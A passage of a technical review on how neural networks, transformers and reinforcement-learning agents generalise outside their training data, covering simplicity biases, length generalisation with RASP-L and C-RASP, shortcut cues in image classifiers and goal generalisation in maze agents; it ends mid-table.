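The oddest exceptions come from causal attention, where each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, as is usual in language models. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer with causal attention but without the position embeddings that mark where each bit stands. It learned the product of two bits out of 16, with one of the two frozen, and they tried eight placements. The leakage was 0.55 for the first two bits with the first one frozen, and 0.47 for the last two with the last one frozen. It was 0.15 in one other placement and at most 0.06 in the remaining five. By the formula above, a leakage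 of 0.55 gives −0.10·x2 and one of 0.47 gives +0.06·x2, where the right answer is −x2. On average, both outputs are close to zero, and only the first has the right sign. With position embeddings restored, the largest leakage was 0.17. Abbe and colleagues offer no theory of why the placement matters.

Finally, the bias can vanish when the input has few or no irrelevant bits. On the product of four bits with one frozen, the encoder-only transformer almost recovered the true function when the input was just those four bits. The leakage fell quickly once a few irrelevant bits were added. On the two sensors, however, the transformer's bias was strong even with very few irrelevant bits.

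### The shortest program instead of the lowest degree

Degree does not reflect which functions are easy for a particular architecture to compute. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure made for transformers, the length of the shortest program for the function in a small language called RASP-L. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a language designed so that each program describes a computation a transformer can carry out. A program is a fixed list of steps without loops or branches. Some steps act on each position separately. Others imitate attention by having each position select the earlier positions that meet some condition and combine their values, for instance by averaging them or taking their minimum. RASP-L leaves out steps that a transformer could represent but would be hard for it to learn, such as most arithmetic on positions.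 Zhou and colleagues predict that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. They devised this prediction mainly to explain when transformers give correct answers on inputs longer than any in training.

They also built a case where the two measures disagree. The input has 20 bits, and the target is AND, which is 1 only if all the bits are 1. Half of the training examples are all ones, and the others have a single 0 among the first fifteen bits, so the last five bits are always 1 in training. In the test, the single 0 is always among the last five.

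The min-degree interpolant ignores the last five bits because they never change in training. Only sixteen different inputs occur in training, so it is a simple sum, x1 + … + x15 − 14. It outputs 1 for every test input, which is right only for the half that are all ones. The transformer was right on all of them. In RASP-L, AND takes one line, which searches the bits for a 0 and outputs 1 if there is none. Ignoring the last five bits would take extra steps without improving the fit. Zhou and colleagues report that the result does not hold for multilayer perceptrons, so the explanation must involve the architecture as well as the data.

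Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because the target depends on all 20 input bits. Their experiments with small inputs suggest that such exceptions fade once the input has clearly more bits than the target depends on. The reply is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because those experiments used products of two and four bits, not AND.

RASP-L may support the same conclusion. When the input includes irrelevant bits, a program that searches every position for a 0 no longer fits the training data, because a 0 in an irrelevant position should not change the output. The program must then select the relevant positions, and it is no longer obvious that including the frozen ones makes it shorter. Running the AND task with irrelevant bits added would test the reply directly. The original test also covered only five of the roughly one million inputs that never occur in training,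 so it does not show that the transformer computes AND on inputs with, say, ten zeros.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that RASP-L has practical drawbacks as a prediction tool. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable, a single transformer layer can sometimes implement several lines of code, and the language is poorly suited to numerical algorithms. The min-degree interpolant is easier to compute, at least when one knows the gap in the training data. RASP-L is more useful for comparing two known candidate functions.

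### Inputs that are not bits

A ReLU network with real-valued inputs computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually becomes a straight line along any straight path out of the training data. For example, a ReLU network that fits y = x² between −1 and 1 cannot follow the parabola indefinitely. From this we can predict the shape of the extrapolation far from the data, but not its slope, and we can predict little about gaps close to the data.

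Pushkin and colleagues studied whether the min-degree prediction carries over to real-valued inputs. For random-features models, this depends on the size of the random weights. They prove that if these weights shrink towards zero while the number of inputs stays fixed, the model learns a function of the lowest possible degree. The proof requires a polynomial activation with no missing powers, and it doesn't guarantee the lowest degree profile. When the target was x2² + x2 + 1 and x1 was always 1 in training, the learned function had the right degree but depended on x1.

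With weights of the usual size and many irrelevant inputs, the prediction breaks down even for a constant. Suppose that the correct output is always 1 and that x1 is always 1 in training. The min-degree interpolant is the constant 1. With the activation (1 + z)², the model instead converges to 0.6 + 0.4·x1, provided the other inputs take at least three values each. At x1 = −4 that gives −1. In experiments with 15 inputs, the weight on x1 varied greatly with the activation:

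| Activation | Weight on x1 (min-degree prediction: 0) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.43 |
| (1 + z)² | 0.37 |
| ReLU shifted down by 1 | 0.22 |
| Softplus (a smoothed ReLU) | 0.21 |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) | 0.01 |

These differences fit the claim in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) that activation functions are essential in producing the simplicity bias. But the choice of activation function made little difference when the target was x1·x2 and at least one of the two inputs was always 1 in training. The ReLU, shifted ReLU, softplus and sigmoid models all learned functions close to x1 + x2 − 1, with a weight of at most 0.04 on the product.

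A transformer failed on a version of that same task. Pushkin and colleagues let each input be −1, 0 or +1, again with at least one of x1 and x2 equal to +1 in every training example, and added thirteen irrelevant inputs. The transformer settled very near

(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1·x2 − x2² + x1²·x2²)/2,

which has degree 4, although x1 + x2 − 1 fits equally well. The polynomial looks complicated, but on these inputs it is simply the smaller of x1 and x2:

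| x1 | x2 | True product | x1 + x2 − 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Taking a minimum is a basic operation in RASP-L, so by that measure this function may well be simple despite its degree. It is also related to AND, because when the two readings are bits, the smaller is +1 only if both are +1. Only two of the fifteen inputs matter here, so a shortage of irrelevant inputs cannot explain the exception.

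The learning rate complicates the comparison with bits. At the lower rate that Abbe and colleagues used, the coefficients hadn't settled after six million steps. The largest was probably the one on x1·x2, so the function was not approaching x1 + x2 − 1 at that rate either.

Pushkin and colleagues also find that bits are special for random features because of how their values are encoded. The min-degree theorem holds again for a broad class of activations if q possible values are encoded as q equally spaced points on the unit circle of complex numbers. The values +1 and −1 are the case q = 2. Encoding more than two values as ordinary integers breaks this pattern.

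### Low sensitivity

Another candidate measure is sensitivity, the number of input bits whose flip changes the output. The average sensitivity of x1·x2 over all inputs is 2, because flipping either bit always changes the result. The average for the rule "both sensors read +1" is 1. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for transformers to favour low sensitivity. For long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights ruin the fit. The paper adds that this result has no direct implications for real-world generalisation, where low sensitivity is not necessarily an advantage.

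Average sensitivity extends to functions with numerical outputs as the sum of the influences of all bits. This equals the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number of bits in its product. For the two sensors, the sum is 2a² + 2(1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 0.5. Minimising sensitivity therefore predicts an output of −1 when both sensors read −1, whereas the min-degree interpolant gives −3. The transformer of Abbe and colleagues came close to −3. The transformer in the 2026 retest had an implied leakage of 0.41, which corresponds to an output of about −1.4, nearer to the prediction from sensitivity. But with one of the two bits frozen, minimising the same sum gives a leakage of 1/3, while the measured values were mostly near zero, so neither measure fits all the results.

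Degree penalises a large product much more heavily than sensitivity does. In a random-features model, going from a single bit to a product of two multiplies the penalty by d, whereas the sum of influences only doubles. The two measures can therefore rank the same functions differently. For example, FIRST, the function that returns the first bit of the input, has degree 1, about as low as a function can have. But flipping the first bit always changes the output, so no input has a sensitivity of zero. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer is certain to have inputs where no single flip changes its output, and concludes that transformers should be effectively unable to learn FIRST. However, the transformers in the frozen-bit experiments mostly learned to return a single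 bit, so they evidently can learn such functions on 16-bit inputs. A theorem about sufficiently long inputs may not apply at the lengths someone cares about.

A preference for low-sensitivity functions can also mislead a network when the training data covers every possible input. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies training data in which noise has flipped some of the input bits, but the labels still follow the clean bits. The function that best predicts the labels from the noisy bits is often less sensitive than the target function. Across 3,200 random functions of a few bits, transformers tended to learn the target less well when this difference in sensitivity was larger.

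Average sensitivity may be a poor predictor of which function a language model will learn. According to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), the measure is hard to extend to the real-valued functions that deep networks compute, and it does not capture the simplicity that language models show in practice.

### Checking that the training data really leaves the output open

All of these predictions start from a list of functions that fit the training data, and it is easy to make that list too long. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers on cellular automata, which are rows of bits where a fixed rule computes each bit's next value from its neighbourhood. One rule takes the exclusive-or of three neighbouring bits, which is their product when the bits are written as ±1. Gray removed one of the eight neighbourhood patterns from all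 direct training by leaving predictions of its next value out of the error. As with the two sensors, guessing the missing value from the most similar patterns gives the wrong answer.

The transformers nevertheless recovered the missing entry in some runs. With 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. After 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the patterns where training had failed at first. For another rule, with 8 of 32 patterns missing, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 97% on the missing patterns.

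These networks had to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input to the next step. A wrong value for the missing pattern therefore caused errors one step later, in places where the correct value did count. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that one step determines none of the missing outputs, while two steps determine all of them. When the transformers predicted only one step of the 32-pattern rule, their accuracy on the missing patterns was 63%, about the same as always guessing the most common output for those patterns.

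This is consistent with the argument that data cannot settle an unseen output. In the multi-step version, functions that are wrong on the missing pattern are not interpolants, because they do not fit the training data. Before using any measure of simplicity, one should therefore check whether a later output in the training data depends on the supposedly missing one. Such a dependence makes the right answer learnable but does not guarantee that the network learns it, and 72 of the 80 runs failed.

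## Inputs longer than any in training

Every training set has a longest input, and models in use often receive longer ones. This is probably the most common way for models to encounter inputs outside the range of their training data. *Length generalization* means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. For many tasks, a training set can't include every possible input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. In addition, for example, there are about a million pairs of three-digit numbers and about 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers.

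### Parity with a limited number of −1s

The parity of k bits, each +1 or −1, is their product. Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so an input with only a few −1s is like a short input padded with +1s. Abbe and colleagues therefore treat the number of −1s as the input's length and limit training to inputs with at most r of them. They prove that exactly one function of degree at most r fits such data, so that function is the min-degree interpolant.

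To see why, let zi be 1 if xi is −1 and 0 otherwise, so that xi = 1 − 2zi. Any function of the bits is also a sum of products of z's, with the same degree. In a function of degree at most r, the training data fix the coefficients one after another. The input without any −1 fixes the constant, the inputs with one −1 fix the coefficients of single z's, and so on up to products of r z's. For parity, a product of j z's has the coefficient (−2)^j. On an input with m −1s, the interpolant therefore outputs

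1 − 2m + 4·C(m, 2) − … + (−2)^r·C(m, r),

where C(m, j), or "m choose j", is the number of ways to pick j items out of m.

For three bits and at most one −1 in training, this is 1 − 2m, which equals x1 + x2 + x3 − 2:

| Number of −1s | Occurs in training? | True parity | x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | no | +1 | −3 |
| 3 | no | −1 | −5 |

With two bits, the same formula gives x1 + x2 − 1, so the two sensors are the smallest case of this problem.

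The theorem also implies that the mean squared error for parity of k bits is at least the square of C(k − 1, r). Over all possible inputs, parity averages 0 and the interpolant averages either C(k − 1, r) or −C(k − 1, r), and the mean squared error cannot be smaller than the square of the mean error. For three bits and r = 1, the bound is 4 and the actual error is 8, because half of the inputs are unseen and each of those has a squared error of 16. For 15 bits and r = 6, the bound is about 9 million, and on the input with fifteen −1s the interpolant gives 242,815 instead of −1.

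Abbe and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on the parity of 15 bits, first limiting each training input to at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 −1s, and then with no limit. The lower the limit, the less weight the network put on the product of all 15 bits and the more it put on low-degree terms. This is the predicted direction, but it does not show that the network learned the min-degree interpolant. The task was also a hard test of the prediction, because it had no irrelevant bits and multilayer perceptrons tend to keep part of the high-degree term.

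### New positions are frozen bits

Chen and colleagues consider any function of bits, not just parity. In their setting, only the first few positions vary in training and the rest are always +1, but all of them vary in use. The new positions are therefore frozen bits, which the min-degree interpolant ignores, so it is right on longer inputs only if the correct answer does not depend on them.

Choosing a different function that fits the training data exactly does not help in general, just as no guess for the sensors' fourth row was better overall. Chen and colleagues prove that all such functions have the same total expected error when it is summed over every possible true function that agrees with the data. Handling longer inputs correctly therefore takes prior knowledge. For example, someone who has seen only three-digit sums can add four-digit numbers because they know that every column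 works the same way.

A model's design can include such knowledge by reusing the same weights at different positions. Chen and colleagues compare two kinds of position embedding in a simplified attention layer. Absolute embeddings give each position its own vector, and the layer learns a weight of zero for every interaction between two new positions. Relative embeddings depend only on the distance between two positions, so a new pair reuses the weight of a training pair the same distance apart. The layer then generalizes to longer inputs unless the target depends on distances that never occurred in training.

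The number of symbols can be a poor measure of a problem's size. The sum 1 + 1234 has fewer symbols than 123 + 123 but more columns. When numbers have different lengths, you can't tell from the distance between two digits whether they belong to the same column. Chen and colleagues designed an embedding that compares distances to landmarks such as the plus and equals signs. A transformer with this embedding learned four-digit addition (with the digits reversed) and extended it to five digits, while one with ordinary relative embeddings failed.

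The impossibility argument applies only if training contains no long inputs. Chen and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which adding a tiny share of long sequences to the training data greatly improved length generalization. They argue that this works because even a few five-digit sums rule out the function that ignores every digit after the third.

### Which tasks extend

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on one task at a time. They drew training lengths uniformly from 1 to a maximum and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right.

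| Task | Longest training input | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from a to b | 50 | 100 | nearly perfect |
| Find the most frequent of 52 symbols | 10 | 60 | median accuracy 50% |
| Sort numbers | 35 | 50 | strong |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | 40 | 50 | perfect |
| Copy a string of only two symbols | various | 50 | failure |
| Add two numbers | various | 5 or more beyond training | no better than chance |
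| Parity | various | 5 or more beyond training | no better than chance |

Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a short program can solve the task at every length. The program must be written in RASP-L, their language for computations that suit a transformer. To count from a to b, a model can look up the two endpoints, read the last number it wrote, stop if that number is b, and otherwise add 1. These steps are the same however long the sequence is. To copy a string without repeats, it can find the current symbol in the input and output the symbol after it.

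With only two symbols, that search finds many matches, so the model would have to calculate positions, which RASP-L mostly forbids. Addition also requires calculating positions, to match up the digits. Parity is hard because the obvious method updates a running result once per bit, but a transformer performs a fixed number of steps before each output, however long the input is.

The min-degree interpolant of separate input bits would fail on all seven tasks, because their answers depend on the new positions. The four successes therefore show how much the transformer's shared weights matter. The training procedure also helped. Zhou and colleagues packed several examples into one long context window and shifted them at random, so the model trained on even the last positions in the window, and only the length of the individual problems was new at test time.

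Success also requires varied training lengths. When all the counting sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize to longer ones at all. Such data fits a program that stops after a fixed number of outputs just as well as one that stops at b.

### Index hints, reversed digits and scratchpads

If a model fails on longer inputs because of the form of the task, rewriting the task can fix the failure. One way is to add *index hints*, which are labels that mark matching positions. With hints, 54 + 37 becomes a5 b4 + a3 b7, and the model can find the digits to add by searching for a letter instead of calculating a position.

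Reversing the answer, so that it reads b1 a9, makes the carry easy to work out as well. A column produces a carry exactly when its two digits add up to more than the digit written below them. Here 4 + 7 is 11 and the model has just written 1, so it must carry. In the usual order, the first digit the model writes can depend on every later column.

Zhou and colleagues tested models that wrote answers in the usual or reversed digit order on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains, such as 381 + 619 in the three-digit case. With hints and reversed answers, most runs were perfect once the training numbers went beyond 40 digits. With hints and the usual order, no run succeeded on sums longer than those in training, although the same models could add longer random numbers, which rarely need long carries. Training on an even mix of carry lengths made the usual order work too. The failures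 therefore depended on carry length as well as number length, which a test on random sums would not have shown.

A *scratchpad* is a series of intermediate results that the model writes before its answer. For parity, Zhou and colleagues had the model write the label of each 1 in the input, followed by the running parity. Each output then needs only one update to the previous result, which the model can read from its own text. Some runs trained on up to 30 bits were perfect on 50-bit inputs, as were all runs trained on up to 40 bits.

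Writing more steps can also hurt performance. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, Zhou and colleagues designed a scratchpad that looks natural to a person but requires a more complicated RASP-L program. Training with this scratchpad was slower, and the final answers on longer inputs were less accurate, than with no scratchpad.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

In 2023, the link between short programs and length generalization was a conjecture, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an extended form of C-RASP, a related language whose programs count earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. Their idealised learner is trained on every input up to half the length of its context window and picks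 a nearly simplest transformer that fits them. If a C-RASP program solves the task and the window is long enough, the chosen transformer gives correct outputs for every length that fits in the window. This is because the limit on complexity leaves finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some finite length, so training on long enough inputs rules them all out.

They also proved that some tasks, including parity and copying arbitrary strings, have no such program. For copying, the reason is that all N arbitrary bits must pass from one half of the input to the other, while the computations covered by the theorem can pass on only about log N bits about the first N symbols.

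Huang and colleagues then trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, the transformers handled the longer inputs on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. One task they failed was deciding whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b". A person or a two-state machine can do this easily, but counts don't show which symbol came last. The successes are somewhat flattering because Huang and colleagues kept trying training settings until one worked on lengths just below 100. They show that a transformer can learn to handle longer inputs on these 13 tasks, not that every training run will produce one that does.

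In principle, a transformer with a scratchpad can carry out any computation. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a fixed set of symbols, the guarantee of length generalization covers only problems in the class TC0, which already contains everything a standard transformer can compute without a scratchpad. If the number of available index hints grows with the input, the guarantee extends to any computation, which gives a theoretical reason why hints help.

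Their scratchpads also record changes of value, so that the model can find the current value by counting changes instead of searching for the latest entry. For parity, the model writes "even" and "odd" alternately until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. Small transformers trained on lengths up to 30 handled length 60 with this format but failed with a more obvious one. On a harder task, tracking the order of five objects through repeated rearrangements, hints extended correct behaviour to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further. These figures come from the best three runs for each format, so a typical run may do worse.

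Kraus and colleagues also put number labels into prompts for three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The labels generally improved accuracy on the rearrangement task and on evaluating logical formulas, and they helped more on longer problems. The problems had lengths of only 10 to 30, so the results show that format affects accuracy at those lengths but don't show that the models went beyond their training data.

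### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees success once training inputs are long enough, but doesn't specify the length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first explicit bounds on that length, for transformers with one or two layers. They show that for any long input there is a shorter one on which the true function and the learned function each behave almost as they do on the long one, for example because it contains each symbol in nearly the same proportion. If the two functions agree on all the short inputs, they must therefore nearly agree on the long one. The required training length grows with the vocabulary size, the size of the weights and the desired accuracy.

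Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs equivalent to two-layer transformers. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether two programs agree on all inputs, by comparing them up to the computed length. But one can write a program that accepts some input exactly when a given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide that for all equations. A computable bound does exist for transformers that compute everything at a fixed precision, as real hardware does, but in the worst case it is exponential in the size of the program.

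Larger models still need long training inputs. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters were trained to add 15-digit numbers and could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit numbers did generalize to 60-digit numbers, and beyond a certain point more examples made little difference.

The newest result, from *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026), concerns how to divide a fixed amount of training text between more examples and longer ones. One task in the paper is to detect whether a string contains every symbol of an alphabet. If there are 15 symbols, the answer is no for every string of length 14 or less, so a model that always answers no fits all its training data, however many of these strings it trains on. Only about three in a million random strings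 of length 15 contain every symbol, compared with about 60% at length 50.

Henry and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for fixed-precision transformers without position embeddings. If the training inputs are shorter than a threshold length, their theory gives no guarantee, however many examples there are. Just above the threshold, the number of examples needed can be enormous, because only a few of them reveal the behaviour that matters on long inputs. With an alphabet of two symbols and a threshold of 10, doubling the training length to 20 cuts the number of examples their bound requires by a factor of at least 512. Further increases in length help less, and the number of examples becomes more important.

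Henry and colleagues trained transformers in the ordinary way and found the same trade-off when they tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. They kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so the failures were not due to poor fit. The theory cannot yet predict the threshold for a real model. It assumes a learner that draws weights at random until they fit, and its constants are too large to give a realistic training length.

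## The same choice in image classifiers, agents and language models

Researchers cannot list every function that fits a training set of photographs, mazes or text, so they name a few candidates. These are usually the intended rule and a *proxy*, a cue or goal that agrees with the intended one throughout training but can differ from it elsewhere. The researchers then test the trained model on inputs where the candidates give different answers. The model may have learned something that is not on the list. Many of the proxies in these experiments sometimes fail even in training, so they are not strictly interpolants, and this affects whether more data can stop the model from relying on them.

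### A simple cue beside a complex one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images from two halves. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other showed a photograph of a car or a truck. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. To find out which half a trained network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another random image. Replacing the photographs had essentially no effect on the accuracy of any of the four standard networks they tested, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

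Shah and colleagues call a cue simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes. A cue that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. A cue for which the classes alternate in five bands along the number line needs four. In artificial data with one simple cue and 249 five-band cues, networks relied only on the simple cue, although any of the 250 was enough to separate the classes. Without the simple cue, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the five-band cues and reached 100% accuracy.

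Networks preferred the simple cue even when it was less accurate than the others. In another data set, the simple cue could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while each of the other cues, now with seven bands, could classify all of them. Six networks of different sizes still relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on test data, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. They scored at least 98% on the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions one by one instead of using the cues that would have classified them correctly.

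Such a network also stays just as confident when every complex cue contradicts the simple one, because its output doesn't depend on the complex cues. A monitor that looks for low confidence would miss the problem. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that misleading cues in real data, such as the background of a photograph, also tend to be simple, but they designed their own data to keep the simple and complex cues cleanly apart.

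*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) explains how a simple cue can keep a network from learning a complex one. The task is similar to the one with the two sensors, because the label is minus the product of two bits. A third bit equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples, and the other bits are noise. During training, the weights on the third bit grow exponentially fast. Once the network is confidently right on the examples where the third bit equals the label, those examples contribute almost nothing to further learning, and the weights that would compute the product barely grow.

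They prove that if λ shrinks fast enough as the number of bits increases, accuracy tends to 100% on inputs that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn the product if the third bit were pure noise. They also have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the product without forgetting the shortcut.

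### When more data helps and when it harms

Marty and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the competition between rules as a question of cost. Imagine sending the labels of N examples to someone who already has the inputs. You could send a rule first and then the extra bits that the recipient needs to recover each label. If the rule gives the correct label a probability p, those extra bits number −log2 p, which is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and 1 for an even guess. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the expected total is

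bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per example,

where the excess is the number of bits beyond what the best possible predictor needs. The theory predicts that a network learns whichever rule has the lowest total.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has 0.2 excess bits per example. A robust rule takes 500 bits and has 0.05 excess bits per example. An environment-specific rule takes 5,000 bits and has no excess. It first identifies each example's source, such as a particular hospital, and then uses patterns peculiar to that source.

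| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **300** | 550 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | **1,000** | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 20,100 | 5,500 | **5,000** |

The robust rule overtakes the shortcut when 0.15·N exceeds 400, at about 2,670 examples. The environment-specific rule overtakes the robust one when 0.05·N exceeds 4,500, at 90,000 examples. As more data is collected from the same hospitals, the model would therefore first become more reliable at a new hospital and later less reliable. Accuracy on held-out data from the familiar hospitals would keep rising, so the later decline would not show up there.

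Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments with opposite colour codes. Red meant "at least 5" in one environment, and green meant it in the other. In some experiments, the last column of pixels held a watermark, one of a fixed set of random patterns for each environment. A network that had memorised the patterns could tell which colour code applied.

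| How often each rule is right | Colour experiment | Watermark experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Shape of the digit | 100% | 85% |
| Watermark and colour together | no informative watermark | 100%, after memorising 100 patterns |

As the training set grows, the theory predicts a switch from colour to shape in the colour experiment and from shape to watermark in the watermark experiment. The colour rule takes few bits to describe, but because it is right only 75% of the time, it adds about 0.81 bits per image. The trained networks switched in the predicted order. In the watermark experiment, their reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate training set sizes and then fell.

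The predicted sizes at which the networks switched also matched the observed sizes well, with a correlation of 0.976 across many versions of the task. Making colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks. The main discrepancy was that the theory predicts sudden switches, whereas the networks switched gradually and used both cues near the crossover.

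How much this supports a theory of simplicity depends on how Marty and colleagues measured the description cost. They scrambled all the cues except one, trained the same kind of network on more and more examples, and added up its excess error until the network stopped improving. By this measure, a rule is simple if this network learns it from few examples. The high correlation shows that learning curves for separate cues predict what happens when the cues compete. It doesn't show that a measure of simplicity defined without reference to the network would predict this as well. The network was also small, with two hidden layers, and real cues are rarely so easy to separate.

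If a proxy never fails in training, both it and the intended rule have zero excess, so N drops out of the formula and the rule with the shorter description wins at every size of training set. More data of the same kind therefore can't remove the preference for the digit in Shah and colleagues' two-part images. The cue with 95% accuracy gives no information for one example in ten, so its excess is about 0.1 bits per example, and the theory predicts that networks would abandon it given enough data. Shah and colleagues' networks did not, so either their training sets were still too small or the theory does not hold for those networks.

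### Strong cues and simple cues

Simplicity isn't the only advantage a proxy can have. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a toy example where both cues are single numbers and the model is linear, so neither cue is simpler. The intended cue has size βc and is always right. The proxy has size βs and is right with probability α. The behaviour of the trained model changes according to whether

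βs·(2α − 1) > βc.

When the weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to how fast the weights on the cues first grow. If the proxy is right 90% of the time, 2α − 1 is 0.8, and the proxy has the advantage if it is more than 1.25 times as large as the intended cue. This condition describes *salience*, meaning how strongly a cue shows up in the input, although the paper calls it a simplicity bias condition.

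The two are hard to tell apart in real images. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect tumours in prostate tissue. They photographed each section twice, once in ten infrared bands that reveal its chemistry and once in ordinary colour after staining. The infrared images contain more information, yet networks trained on them scored 76.4% on new patients, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on the stained images. To check that the infrared images contained the information needed to detect tumours, they used software to convert them into imitation stained images. Networks trained on the imitations scored 83.2%.

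One possible explanation was that the infrared networks used only the average spectrum of each image and ignored the structure of the tissue. Oh and colleagues tested this by retraining the networks on images with all spatial detail removed. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points for stained images but by less than half a point for infrared ones. The infrared networks trained with and without spatial detail agreed on 84% of test images. The ones trained with it did about 5 points better on the training images, so they had learned something about structure, but what they learned did not carry over to new patients.

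Oh and colleagues attribute the failure to simplicity bias. An average spectrum is a simple feature, but in infrared images it is also a very strong one, and the experiments do not show whether its simplicity or its strength caused the failure. The more important practical point may be that 76.4% would have looked acceptable without the stained images for comparison.

### Agents that learn a goal

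An agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region by a fixed route, passing through the cheese if possible. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later.

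Each time the agent changed policy, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell sharply, and its complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient, rose sharply. This coefficient is lower when more ways of changing the weights leave performance almost unchanged. The results fit well with simplicity bias. The agent started with a simple proxy and gave it up because the proxy often failed in training. If the cheese had always been in the corner, heading there would have earned the full reward, and training would not have favored a more complex policy.

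Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose training rewards fit more than one goal. An agent that must reach a red cross earns the same reward whether it pursues red objects, crosses or only red crosses. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects with various colours and shapes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. For some agents, the training maze also contained a second object that earned no reward. They then placed each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

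The agents behaved consistently, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, where a higher score means the agent reaches that object more often. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young also estimated the strength of each feature, meaning roughly how quickly an agent comes to value it when it belongs to the goal:

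| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The diamond is an exception to the agents' general preference for shape over colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Simplicity does not explain this ranking in any obvious way. For example, black is no more complicated than blue, but a black object hardly stands out because the maze walls are also black. Brown and Young connect the general preference for shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the type of image network their agents use.

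Earlier goals also affected what agents valued. Agents trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on a red cross.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a small model of how values change in training. In a simplified version, the value of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training on a goal raises both in proportion to their strengths, until the goal as a whole reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 3 and the strengths are 2 for cross, 1 for red and 0.5 for diamond (these numbers are invented):

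| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
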